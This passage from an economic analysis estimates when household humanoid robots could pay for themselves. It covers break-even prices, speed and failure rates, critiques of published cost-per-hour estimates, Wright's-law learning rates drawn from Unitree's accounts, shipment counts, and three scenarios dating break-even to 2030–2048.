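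Epoch AI's review predicts a large market for a $20,000 robot. Even if that robot saved its owners five hours a week, they would have to value each hour at about $28 for it to pay for itself. Plenty of well-paid people do, but the surveys suggest that most people don't.

Renting is slightly easier to justify. A subscription to 1X's NEO costs about $880 a year less than the buyer in this example pays. If the fee covers repairs, a renter who values an hour at $24 breaks even at just over five hours a week. A renter who values it at $14 needs more than nine, and a two-person home probably doesn't have that much work the robot could do.

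Cheaper machines lower the break-even price of a humanoid. A family that could get three of the seven hours from an Isaac 1 and a robot vacuum would pay at most about $7,200 a year for a humanoid. At $24 an hour, that lowers the break-even price from $23,900 to about $19,400, just under what NEO costs.

A family that already pays a cleaner can make a simpler calculation. A housekeeper's visit usually costs $170 to $220 (Fortune, 2025). If the robot replaced a three-hour visit every week, its break-even price would be $25,000 to $32,600. But if the cleaner still had to come every other week to scrub the shower, the break-even price would halve, and NEO would cost too much.

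### How slow the robot can be

These prices assume that the robot finishes its chores, which depends on its speed and on how long the family lets it run. According to iFixit, NEO needs six minutes of quick charging for each hour of running, so if it starts with a full four-hour battery, it could work for about 7.6 hours of an eight-hour day.

The next table shows the lowest speed ratio at which the chores fit if 90% of the work is acceptable. It includes about 1.1 hours of extra chores a week to make up for the time the owner spends on the robot.

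| When the robot may run | To save 3 hours a week | To save 5 hours | To save 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours every day | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 4 hours every day | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 8 hours, weekdays only | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 8 hours every day | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 16 hours every day | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A robot that did every chore at the speed Memo folds laundry, about 0.15 times a person's, could save five hours a week if its owners were out for eight hours every day, but only three or four if they were at home all weekend. If slow charging limited it to six hours of work in an eight-hour day, the thresholds in those two rows would rise by about a quarter.

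Retired people, who might benefit most from help, may need a faster robot because they are at home more. If they tolerated it moving around for only two hours a day, it would have to work at 0.64 times a person's speed to save them seven hours a week. That is slightly faster than Figure's humanoid at the dishwasher. A family that lets the robot work overnight could use a very slow one if it is quiet.

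### Robots hired by the hour

Customers who hire a robot by the hour pay more when it works slowly. This table gives the highest price worth paying per robot hour, again assuming that 90% of the work is acceptable.

| Value of an hour | Speed ratio 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | $1.90 | $3.20 | $6.30 | $12.60 |
| $24 | $3.20 | $5.40 | $10.80 | $21.60 |
| $33 | $4.50 | $7.40 | $14.90 | $29.70 |
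| $51 (Bay Area cleaner) | $6.90 | $11.50 | $23.00 | $45.90 |

At the Bay Area rate of $51 an hour for a cleaner, Tau's robot would have to work at 0.65 times a person's speed to be worth $30 an hour. Many of Tau's customers would need a faster robot. Maxam reports that Koch, Tau's chief executive, says many of its first customers didn't have a cleaner before, so the robot is saving their own time. For a customer who values that time at $24 an hour, the robot would have to work 1.4 times as fast as a person to be worth the same $30.

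People sometimes pay much more than their usual rate to avoid a particular chore. Tammie Siew, a Tau customer, told Min "I don't want to clean the toilet" and was happy to read or work while the robot did it. If the robot takes 20 minutes to do a five-minute job, Siew pays $10, or $120 per human-equivalent hour. That may well be a fair price for cleaning the toilet, though it would be too much for wiping the kitchen counter.

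A Gatsby visit costs $150, so a customer who would otherwise pay a cleaner $51 an hour breaks even if the visit replaces about three hours of a person's work. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed would replace only 45 minutes of that work in a three-hour visit. According to Geekspin, Gatsby charges the same for an apartment of any size, so the owner of a large apartment gets the best deal if Gatsby lets the robot stay until the work is done.

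### Which improvement helps most?

The next table starts from the $20,000 robot that saves seven hours a week and, for comparison, the earlier estimate of Tau's costs ($42.50 per robot hour, including $12.50 for the machine and $20 for the operator). Both robots work at a quarter of a person's speed. "Half the human help" means five minutes of the owner's time a day instead of ten, or one operator for every two of Tau's robots instead of one per robot.

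| Change | Owned robot, per hour saved | Robot sent out by the hour, per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.40 | $189 |
| Half the price | $10.90 | $161 |
| Twice the working life | $15.00 | $161 |
| Half the human help | $18.80 | $144 |
| Twice the speed | $19.60 | $94 |
| All four | $6.90 | $51 |

An owner gains most from a lower price and least from higher speed. For a company that sends robots out, higher speed helps most, because it spreads the cost of the machine, the operator and the minivan over more housework. This assumes the faster robot cleans more on each visit instead of leaving early. Even with all four improvements, the service would cost about as much as a Bay Area cleaner.

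Speed matters much more when a robot can't finish its chores. A robot that works at 0.15 times a person's speed and is allowed to run only eight hours a day on weekdays does about five of the eight hours of housework each week. This saves the family four hours, at a cost of $36 per hour saved. Doubling the robot's speed lets it finish all the housework and cuts that cost to about $20, but doubling it again cuts the cost by less than another dollar.

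Adding chores can lower the cost per saved hour as much as halving the price. A $20,000 robot that saves three hours a week costs $46 per saved hour. Halving its price or doubling the hours it saves to six would each bring that down to about $24. A software update that let it do the dishes as well would save about 1.7 more hours a week, for a total of about 4.7.

If owners pay for remote help, an hour of an expert's time each week, at $20, would add about $2.90 to the cost of each hour the robot saves. Software that made this help unnecessary would then be worth more to the owner than software that doubled the robot's speed.

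### Why published estimates are so much lower

Several published estimates put the cost of robot labour at a few dollars an hour or less. The table compares their assumptions. Its last column divides each robot's yearly cost by the 364 hours a year that a capable robot might save a household.

| Estimate | Price of robot | Life | Hours of work a year | Published cost per robot hour | Cost per hour saved at home |
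|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holson, about 2024 | $60,000 | 3 years | 2,496 | $10.40 (from $26,000 a year) | $71 |
| William Blair, 2026, for the early 2030s | $20,000–30,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Under $10 | – |
| Todd, early 2025, for the future | $10,000 | 3 years | 8,760 | Under $1 | $18 |
| RethinkX, June 2026 | $10,000 | 5 years | 8,030 | $0.25, before upkeep | $5.50, before upkeep |
| Live in the Future, 2026, for NEO | $20,000 | 5 years | 5,600 | $1.48 | $23 |

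The biggest difference is the number of hours worked. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, expects a $10,000 robot to work around the clock for three years, which brings the hardware cost to about 40 cents an hour. Annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price roughly doubles that. In a home, the same robot with the same upkeep would cost about $18 for each hour saved, because there is so little work for it to do.

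RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) gets its 25 cents in the same way, from a robot that works 22 hours a day. The think tank also argues in the article that the right measure is tasks per hour per dollar, but the 25 cents is a cost per hour, which doesn't reflect how fast the robot works.

Todd's estimate also includes the cost of running the AI model, which household budgets tend to leave out. This might at first have been as much as $10 an hour, but Todd expects efficiency gains to cut it by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would be about $1.20 an hour by now. A slow robot needs about five hours to save its owner one, so running the model would still add about $6 to each hour saved, unless it runs on the robot's own computer. Todd's estimate is for robots that can fully substitute for human workers, and he says demand would be lower for "janky" ones.

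Holson's estimate is less optimistic because it accounts for how slowly the robot works. In the newsletter General Robots, Holson estimates that a robot for a business costs $20,000 a year for hardware, $4,000 for repairs and $2,000 for supervision. The supervision figure assumes that one remote worker looks after 50 robots, far more than anyone manages with home robots today. The robot replaces labour worth $30 an hour for 48 hours a week, or about $75,000 a year. Holson takes off 15% because a robot can't switch between tasks as a person can, then divides by three because it is slow. The robot therefore does about $21,000 of work a year but costs $26,000.

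On those figures, the robot breaks even at about 0.41 times a person's speed. That speed may be hard to reach. General Robots reports that when Holson worked at Everyday Robots, Google's former home-robot project, the team made a special effort to speed up table wiping and got it down to 45 seconds, while a person did a better job in 4.5 seconds.

At the more recent price of $20,000, and with Holson's other assumptions, a robot costs about $12,700 a year and pays for itself at only a fifth of a person's speed. A business can use the robot for 2,496 hours a year. Sacra's *Humanoids need under $60K and human speed* sets a stricter test for factories and warehouses, where a slow robot can delay the work around it.

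William Blair expects operating costs to fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s but doesn't say what hours or working life it assumes. The $20,000 robot in this section, owned by the household and run for about 1,870 hours a year, already costs roughly $4 an hour. But if a household pays $10 an hour for a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed, a human-equivalent hour costs $44.

The bank's full report, *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It calls the timeline for mature humanoids "opaque" and puts meaningful commercial use about five years away. It also discloses that William Blair does, or seeks to do, business with companies it covers.

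### Does NEO already cost $1.48 an hour?

The $1.48 an hour figure comes from Live in the Future's *Three Companies Opened Humanoid Robot Factories in 120 Days*, which spreads NEO's price over 16 hours of work a day, 350 days a year, for five years. It adds $3,000 a year for maintenance, $1,200 a year for software and 2 cents an hour for electricity. The total, about $8,300 a year, is higher than this section's estimate for an owner. The hourly figure is low only because that total is divided by 5,600 hours of work a year.

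If a NEO works at a quarter of a person's speed and does 90% of the work acceptably, a home with eight hours of suitable chores a week keeps it busy for about 1,870 hours a year, not 5,600. This raises the cost to $4.40 per robot hour. Dividing by the speed ratio gives $17.60, and allowing for the unacceptable work gives $19.60 per human-equivalent hour. Counting the owner's ten minutes a day raises the cost to about $22.60 per hour saved, 15 times the published figure. If the robot saves only three hours a week, the cost is about $53 per hour saved.

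A faster robot would barely change this. A home that kept a NEO busy for 16 hours a day would still pay $6.60 per human-equivalent hour at today's speeds, and it would need three times as much housework for the robot as the average two-person home has.

Live in the Future adjusts for how much of a job a robot can do, and concludes that NEO is cheaper than a $19-an-hour warehouse worker if it can do 7.8% of the tasks. This holds only if those tasks can fill 16 hours a day, and a home doesn't have enough of them. A robot that could do 7.8% of a couple's 17 hours of weekly housework would save them at most 1.4 hours a week, at a cost of about $116 per hour saved.

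The article lists several weaknesses, including its assumption of a five-year life, which may be "wildly optimistic" for a machine with dozens of moving joints. In June, Live in the Future (2026) put a humanoid's cost at $5.11 an hour, three and a half times as much. So little is known about upkeep and working life that a figure given to the nearest cent is misleading.

### Conclusions that survive other assumptions

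The break-even price depends on several guesses, some more than others. If a robot lasts three to eight years and saves three to seven hours a week, and its owner values an hour at $14 to $33, the break-even price ranges from about $4,100 in the worst case to $42,500 in the best.

A robot that costs less than $4,000 and saves three hours a week is therefore worth buying for every household in the range. A humanoid like Tau's is too expensive for any of them, even at the $50,000 it costs to make. NEO falls in between, and whether it pays for itself depends mostly on how many chores it learns and what its owner's time is worth.

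For people who value an hour at $14 or less, though, $20,000 is too much under almost any assumptions. Even if NEO lasted eight years, needed no paid repairs for the first three and saved seven hours a week, each saved hour would cost a little over $14.

At today's speeds, a robot with a full-time American operator can't break even, however cheap the robot is. For the work a cleaner does in an hour, the operator alone costs more than the $33 the cleaner charges on average. If one operator looked after five robots, each working at half a person's speed, $25 of that $33 would be left for the machine and its delivery.

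## How far does the price fall as more robots are made?

If the cost of building a humanoid falls by 20% each time total production doubles, makers will have to build about 7 million to bring the cost from $50,000 down to $10,000. If it falls by only 10%, they will have to build about 2 billion. The accounts of the Chinese maker Unitree are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 7% to 20% per doubling, depending on which of its robots are counted in total production. A home robot that already costs $20,000 to build would need far fewer doublings to reach $10,000.

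### Wright's law

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that production costs fall by a fixed percentage every time the total number made doubles. As a formula, this is

C(x) = C₀·(x/x₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the cost of one robot today, x₀ is the number built so far, and C(x) is the cost once the total reaches x. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of 0.32, and one of 10% to a b of 0.15.

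Each of Tau's humanoids costs $50,000 to make, and about 50,000 humanoids had been shipped worldwide by autumn 2026. Starting from those figures, a 20% learning rate, meaning that the cost falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles, would bring the cost to $40,000 after one doubling and $32,000 after two. It would reach $10,000 after 7.2 doublings, when the total would be 148 times the starting number. At a 10% learning rate, the same fall would take 15.3 doublings, and the total would be about 40,000 times the starting number.

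| Learning rate | Total robots needed to go from $50,000 to $10,000 | Total robots needed to go from $20,000 to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 billion | 4.8 million |
| 15% | 48 million | 960,000 |
| 20% | 7.4 million | 430,000 |
| 25% | 2.4 million | 270,000 |

Each doubling of cumulative production takes as many robots as all previous production. If makers built a steady 100,000 robots a year from now on, the first doubling would take six months and the fifth would take eight years. Costs therefore fall more slowly once output stops growing, as *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) points out.

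### Which learning rate fits a humanoid?

Analysts often assume a learning rate of 20%. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) describes that rate as common in industry but says rates vary widely. Todd uses it because solar power has become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and mentions estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), the economist William Nordhaus considers values between 0 and 0.5 realistic for the learning exponent b, which means learning rates of up to 29%. Accounts differ even for the aircraft Wright studied. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives a rate of 20%, while *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* gives 10% to 15%, measured in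 hours of labour.

Cars are a closer model for a humanoid than solar panels are, since they also combine motors, gears, wiring and a lot of assembly. Solar panels are a poor model because they have no moving parts and factories make the same flat panel repeatedly. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). But Ford built essentially one car for nearly two decades, whereas humanoid makers bring out a new design every year or so and must relearn part of the job each time.

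Measured rates also tend to overstate how much mass production lowers costs. If a company spends more on research while making more robots, a simple fit attributes the savings from both to volume, a problem that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* describes. Unitree, for example, doubled its research spending in 2025, to 145 million yuan ($21 million at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), while selling over twelve times as many humanoids as in 2024.

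Unitree's robot dogs are a better guide than solar panels or cars because they share some parts with its humanoids. The company sold 2,403 dogs in 2022 at an average of 38,600 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. In the first nine months of 2025, the average price was about 27,500 yuan. Unitree's gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) rose from about 44% to 57% over that period, so the cost of making a dog fell from roughly 21,500 yuan to 11,900. Cumulative sales doubled nearly four times, which gives a learning rate (the fall in cost with each doubling) of about 15%. If Unitree had sold 2,400 dogs before 2022, the rate would be about 18%. Both rates are rough because the mix of small and large dogs changed.

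### Unitree's humanoids got cheaper mainly for buyers

Unitree's humanoids have become much cheaper. The full-sized H1 came out in August 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan. The medium-sized G1 followed in May 2024, starting at 85,000 yuan. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* describes the G1 as the company's first humanoid to reach customers at scale. The R1 Air now starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,400), 95% less than the H1.

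Most of that drop comes from selling smaller robots, which need less powerful motors. The H2 is a fairer comparison because it is full-sized, like the H1. It costs $29,900, about two-thirds less than the H1 did three years earlier.

But prices fell much faster than costs. The table uses gross margins from Unitree's stock-market prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), and sales totals from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The costs are calculated from these figures.

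| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Gross margin | Cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $87,000 | 88% | $11,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | $38,000 | 69% | $12,000 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | $24,000 | 63% | $9,000 |

Over two years, the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% and the average cost of making them by only about 16%, so its margin on them shrank. Live in the Future concludes from Unitree's improved margins that costs fell faster than prices, but that is true only of the company as a whole. Humanoids were so scarce in 2023 that Unitree could charge eight times what they cost to make, and it has since given up part of that profit. In its prospectus, Unitree warns against comparing the first five robots with later ones, and says it deliberately cut prices in 2025 to strengthen its position.

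From 2024 to 2025 the cost per humanoid fell by 24%, while the total number sold doubled 3.8 times. This means the cost fell by only 7% with each doubling (the learning rate), and some of that drop came from buyers switching to the smaller G1 rather than from learning.

Direct state aid explains little of Unitree's low price. The company received 17.7 million yuan in government grants in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to humanoids, it would have come to about $500 per robot, or 2% of the average price. That figure excludes any subsidies to Unitree's suppliers or to the public bodies that buy its robots.

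A price war could cut prices further without any progress in manufacturing. If competition pushed Unitree's margin on humanoids from 63% down to 30%, its average price would fall from $24,000 to about $13,000. If costs fell 20% with each doubling of production, the same price cut would take almost three doublings with the margin unchanged.

Unitree can still cut its manufacturing costs. Its chairman, Wang Xingxing, credits its low costs to making its own core parts and bargaining harder with suppliers as it grows (Zheng, 2026, *募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Workers still assemble most of the robots by hand, and at the end of 2025 the company's production machinery was worth only about $1.6 million. Automating assembly might bring a one-time drop in cost that past learning rates don't reflect.

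### The starting count matters as much as the rate

The 7% figure counts only humanoids, starting from the few hundred Unitree had already made. But Unitree had also spent years making robot dogs, which share motors and other parts with its humanoids. If the dogs are included, its total output rose from at most 18,000 robots to about 41,000 during 2025. That is a little over one doubling, so the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of up to 20%.

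The two rates give similar forecasts when each is used with its own starting count. If Unitree built another 100,000 humanoids and no more robot dogs, total production on the humanoid-only count would double 4.2 times and cost would fall by 26%. On the combined count, production would double 1.8 times and cost would fall by 33%. Applying the combined count's 20% rate to the humanoid-only count's 4.2 doublings would wrongly predict a fall of 61%.

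The same reasoning applies to parts that other industries already make in huge numbers, such as battery cells, cameras and computer chips. Adding a few million robots would barely change the total output of these parts, so it wouldn't make them much cheaper. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) deals with this by applying learning only to the parts of a plant that should benefit from repetition. If $5,000 of a humanoid's $50,000 cost went on parts that got no cheaper, the other $45,000 would have to fall to $5,000 to reach the $10,000 target. At a 20% learning rate, that would take 46 million robots instead of 7.4 million.

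Costs can also fall faster when a company has built few robots. Sunday's Memo costs about $20,000 to build by hand. If the company had made 100 Memos and learned mostly from its own production, a 20% learning rate would halve that cost by the time it had built about 860. This is partly why startups can promise steep early price cuts, and why those cuts are a poor guide to prices over the next million robots.

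### How many humanoids companies ship, and who buys them

Research firms agree that humanoid robot shipments are growing very quickly, but their counts for 2025 differ. Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations, and CGTN (2026) reports that IDC counted 18,000.

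Estimates of global shipments vary more for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 robots, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites an IDC figure of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 from China alone. The counts probably differ partly because they use different definitions of a humanoid. Unitree, for example, leaves wheeled robots with two arms out of its own total.

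| Counted by | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 in 2026 |
| IDC | 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | Over 750,000 in 2030 |
| Count reported by TechNode | – | 19,100 | 60,000 in 2026; 500,000 in 2030 |
| Chinese industry committee | – | Over 40,000, China only | – |

Makers shipped another 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to over 38,000 by Counterpoint's count, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Adding the 16,000 from 2025 and a few thousand from earlier years gives a total of somewhat more than 50,000 so far. The Chinese company AgiBot alone had made 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

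Very few of these robots do housework. IDC found that 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, where robots record training data, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, research and data collection at over 60%, customer service and guiding visitors at 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehouses at 5%. That leaves at most 3% for everything else, including homes. TechNode, however, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. The firms may classify the same robots differently. For example, a robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

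The average price across the whole market is a bad measure of learning. Koetsier reports that the average fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in the year to mid-2026. But IDC's revenue and shipments for all of 2025 imply an average of $24,400, so prices must have dropped to about $20,000 in the second half of that year and then risen by half. Buyers probably chose a different mix of small and full-sized models, since robots are very unlikely to have become that much harder to build.

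### Todd's route to a billion robots

Todd's 2025 essay contains the most optimistic well-known forecast that applies Wright's law to humanoids. It starts from a cost of $100,000 and output of about 10,000 robots a year. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling, ten doublings would multiply output by about 1,000 and bring the cost down to roughly $10,000, about what it costs to manufacture a car. A humanoid needs a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks it could eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

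Todd bases an estimate of robot production on car companies, which switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it possible in under five years. Without the car factories, an industry that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled its output annually would need 17 years to reach a billion. Todd guesses that very advanced AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past.

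The calculation uses yearly output, but Wright's law applies to the total number ever made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) corrects this by starting from a total of 100,000 robots and multiplying it by 100,000. That is 16.6 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the total reduction would be 97.5%, from $100,000 to about $2,500. Both starting counts were probably too high, since IDC's figures imply that makers shipped only about 3,000 humanoids in 2024. With a lower starting count, the early doublings would take fewer robots.

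Weight is a weaker part of the argument, because a car is mostly body panels, glass and seats, while more than half the cost of a humanoid is in its joints. Making a billion robots a year with 31 joints each, like Unitree's H2, would take 31 billion actuators a year, and a factory that presses steel doors can't simply start making actuators.

A reader whose comment Todd reprints argues that factories are rarely the bottleneck. Big car plants depend on layers of suppliers that fill whole regions, and one missing part can stop the line. The reader adds that robots need precise joints and long calibration, that laboratories build them by hand, and that scaling up would take 20 years. The reader thinks the chambers used to make computer chips, which cost $3 million each, are a better comparison than cars.

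The point about suppliers is good, and nothing since has weakened it, but the comparison with chip-making equipment looks wrong. The reader assumes a robot with 240 degrees of freedom, more than three times as many as NEO has. Unitree also assembles its robots largely by hand, and it built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025 at a cost of about $9,000 each. Building them didn't require the precision of a chip factory, at least for walking and dancing.

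### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

Forecasts of shipments have so far been too low. In April 2026, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Surge 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that China's output would almost double that year. By Counterpoint's count, worldwide shipments through September were already 2.4 times the total for 2025, and nearly all of the robots came from Chinese makers. Also in April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. IDC raised that to 750,000 within six months.

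Forecasts of where the robots would be used look too optimistic. Counterpoint Research expected 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027 to go to logistics, manufacturing and car-making. In the first half of 2026, 18% went to manufacturing and warehouses.

It's too early to judge forecasts of cost. William Blair says that its lowest forecast, $20,000 per robot instead of today's $100,000, implies a hardware market of nearly $2 trillion. That is about 100 million robots, or 11 doublings from today's total. These figures imply a learning rate of about 14%, close to the rate for Unitree's robot dogs and well below Todd's 20%. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) mentions a forecast by the bank RBC of a $9 trillion market by 2050, but the forecast gives no price per robot, so it can't be used to calculate a learning rate.

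If yearly shipments grew steadily from IDC's figure of about 55,000 in 2026 to its figure of 750,000 in 2030, makers would have built roughly 1.5 million humanoids by then. Starting from 50,000, the total would have doubled nearly five times. A robot that costs $50,000 now would then cost about $17,000 if each doubling cut the cost by 20%, $22,000 at 15% and $30,000 at 10%. One that costs $20,000 now would cost about $7,000, $9,000 or $12,000 at the same rates.

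### What could stop the fall

Magnets are a bigger problem for supply than for cost, because a maker that can't get them can't build robots at all. If a humanoid contains 3 kilograms of neodymium magnets at $100 a kilogram, they take up $300 of a $10,000 budget, and the maker could afford even a doubling of the price.

Makers can design around some scarce parts. The precision screws that push a joint in a straight line are hard to grind accurately, but Unitree makes its own motors and gears, and 1X moves NEO's joints with cords. Dexterous hands are harder to design around, though simple grippers avoid most of their cost. Most humanoids shipped so far were bought for walking, performing or research, so total shipments overstate how much practice the industry has had at making good hands. If makers had built only 5,000 robots with dexterous hands, the cost of hands could fall quickly at first,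 but from a high starting point.

At a 20% learning rate, a 25% tariff on an imported robot cancels the price cut from one doubling of production, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A ban, like the one the US Federal Communications Commission has moved towards, would do more damage, because Chinese companies make 95% of all humanoids. American makers would keep their home market but would have to learn from a small fraction of the world's output, perhaps with more expensive parts. Chinese makers would also lose volume. The summary published with saranormous's English translation of Unitree's prospectus lists export controls among the company's three biggest risks.

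Safety certification is more likely to delay cheap robots than to prevent them. William Blair says American regulators and standards bodies are still drafting the rules for unsupervised use. If testing a design cost $20 million, it would add $10,000 per robot spread over 2,000 robots, but only $20 per robot spread over a million. A maker that changes its design every year might have to pay for much of the testing again.

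Warranty and support don't get much cheaper with volume, because they depend on people's wages. If a robot needed one $300 repair visit a year, a three-year warranty would add $900 to the maker's costs whether the robot cost $50,000 or $5,000 to build. An hour of remote help a week would add another $3,100 over the three years. A robot that cost $5,000 to build could then cost its maker $9,000 in total, which limits how far the price can fall until the robots become more reliable.

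### Who buys the robots before they are useful?

Households won't buy many robots until robots are cheap and useful, but makers can't cut costs much until somebody buys a lot of them. Makers could get past this by selling at a loss. Suppose they charged $10,000 per robot and their costs fell 20% each time cumulative production doubled. If a robot costs $20,000 to build today, they would lose about $1.1 billion before costs fell to that price, a little more than the roughly $900 million Unitree raised when it went public. If a robot costs $50,000 today, they would lose about $32 billion.

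Household demand couldn't easily bring the cost of the $50,000 robot down to $10,000 either. That would take 7.4 million sales, and only about 6.5 million American households say they would pay $10,000.

Some of the volume can come from other buyers who have little need for a robot that does housework, such as universities that want one to experiment on and theme parks that want one to draw a crowd. These customers have paid Unitree enough to make a healthy profit, and nearly half of the money it planned to raise from its listing will go into AI models that could make the robots more useful, according to Zheng. Eastmoney reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026.

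But demand for robots as a novelty can fade. Many of AgiBot's small humanoids go to companies that rent them out for performances, and Unitree warns that prices could come under pressure if demand for such rentals falls. Unitree's profit, excluding one-off items, fell by 53% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because its expenses grew quickly, but revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter, according to Global Times.

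Factories and warehouses buy fewer humanoids, about 4,000 in the first half of 2026 going by Counterpoint's market shares, but makers learn more from these orders that they can use in a home robot. A robot that moves parts all day needs durable joints and working hands or grippers, as a kitchen robot does, while building a dancing robot mostly gives its maker practice with legs.

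## When could price and throughput reach break-even together?

If production, costs and software all improve at moderate rates, a home robot could pay for itself in a high-income household by about 2033 and in an average one by about 2035. If all three improve quickly, it could do so in both in 2030. If they improve slowly, a high-income household would wait until about 2040, and the price might never fall far enough for an average one.

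### Three scenarios

All three scenarios use the robot from the break-even table that saves a two-person home seven hours a week. The average household values an hour at $14, the most that 61% of Americans would pay, so it breaks even if the robot costs $13,300. The high-income household values an hour at $33, the average hourly price of a cleaner, and breaks even at $33,400.

To finish the work in eight hours each weekday, the robot also needs a speed ratio of 0.24, compared with about 0.15 when Memo folds laundry. At least 90% of its work has to be acceptable. The starting failure rate is 44%, from Figure's September test in 30 unfamiliar homes. That test covered only living rooms, towels and beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), so the failure rate for all housework is probably higher.

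The price starts at $50,000, which is what one of Tau's robots costs to make and leaves nothing for support or profit.

| Assumption | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the total number of humanoids made | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| Learning rate | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Time for the speed ratio to double | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Time for failures, and so interventions, to halve | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
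| Delay between capable software and a robot that families can buy and leave alone | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The scenarios' learning rates cover most of the range that fits Unitree's accounts. Their failure rates are harder to justify. Folding failures fell about eightfold between SpeedFolding in 2022 and Memo in 2026, halving about every 16 months, but folding has had more attention than most chores, so the middle scenario assumes slower progress for housework as a whole.

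The slow scenario would require production to slump to about 25,000 humanoids in the next year, fewer than makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026. In the middle scenario, makers would build about 400,000 in 2030, well below IDC's forecast of 750,000.

| Condition | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ratio reaches 0.24 | 2033 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Failures fall to 10% | 2035 | 2031 | 2029 |
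| Capable robot on sale | 2040 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Price reaches $33,400 | 2033 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Price reaches $13,300 | 2048 | 2035 | 2030 |
| **High-income household breaks even** | 2040 | 2033 | 2030 |
| **Average household breaks even** | 2048 | 2035 | 2030 |

In every scenario, the high-income household breaks even once robots are capable enough, but the average household has to wait for the price to fall. In the middle scenario, total production doubles every year, which lowers the price by 15% a year, to $42,500 after one year and about $13,600 after eight. With a learning rate of 20%, the same growth would cut the cost to a fifth of its starting level in about seven years.

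The 2048 date is barely credible because makers would first have to sell about 300 million robots at prices an average family shouldn't pay. Prices would probably stop falling much earlier. Such a family would do better with a cheaper wheeled machine like Isaac 1, if it worked as promised.

The break-even year depends heavily on the starting price. If 1X can cover its costs by selling NEO at $20,000, the price would fall to the average household's break-even level in 2033, 2029 or 2028, depending on the scenario. For both households, the price would then be low enough before the robot was capable enough, so they would break even in the same year.

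### Why one condition isn't enough

If production follows the fast scenario and software follows the slow one, a humanoid would cost $13,300 by autumn 2030 but would still fail at more than a fifth of its tasks. Families couldn't safely leave it alone until 2040. If it saved only one hour a week in the meantime, it would be worth $1,900 to the average household. A remote operator wouldn't make it economic, because the operator's wages alone would cost more than a cleaner.

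With the speeds reversed, a capable robot would go on sale in 2030 for about $39,000. Even the high-income household would have to wait until 2033 for the price to fall to $33,400. Some people would buy earlier, though, because a robot that saved seven hours a week would cost about $49 per saved hour at a price of $50,000, slightly less than the $51 an hour that an average Bay Area cleaner charges.

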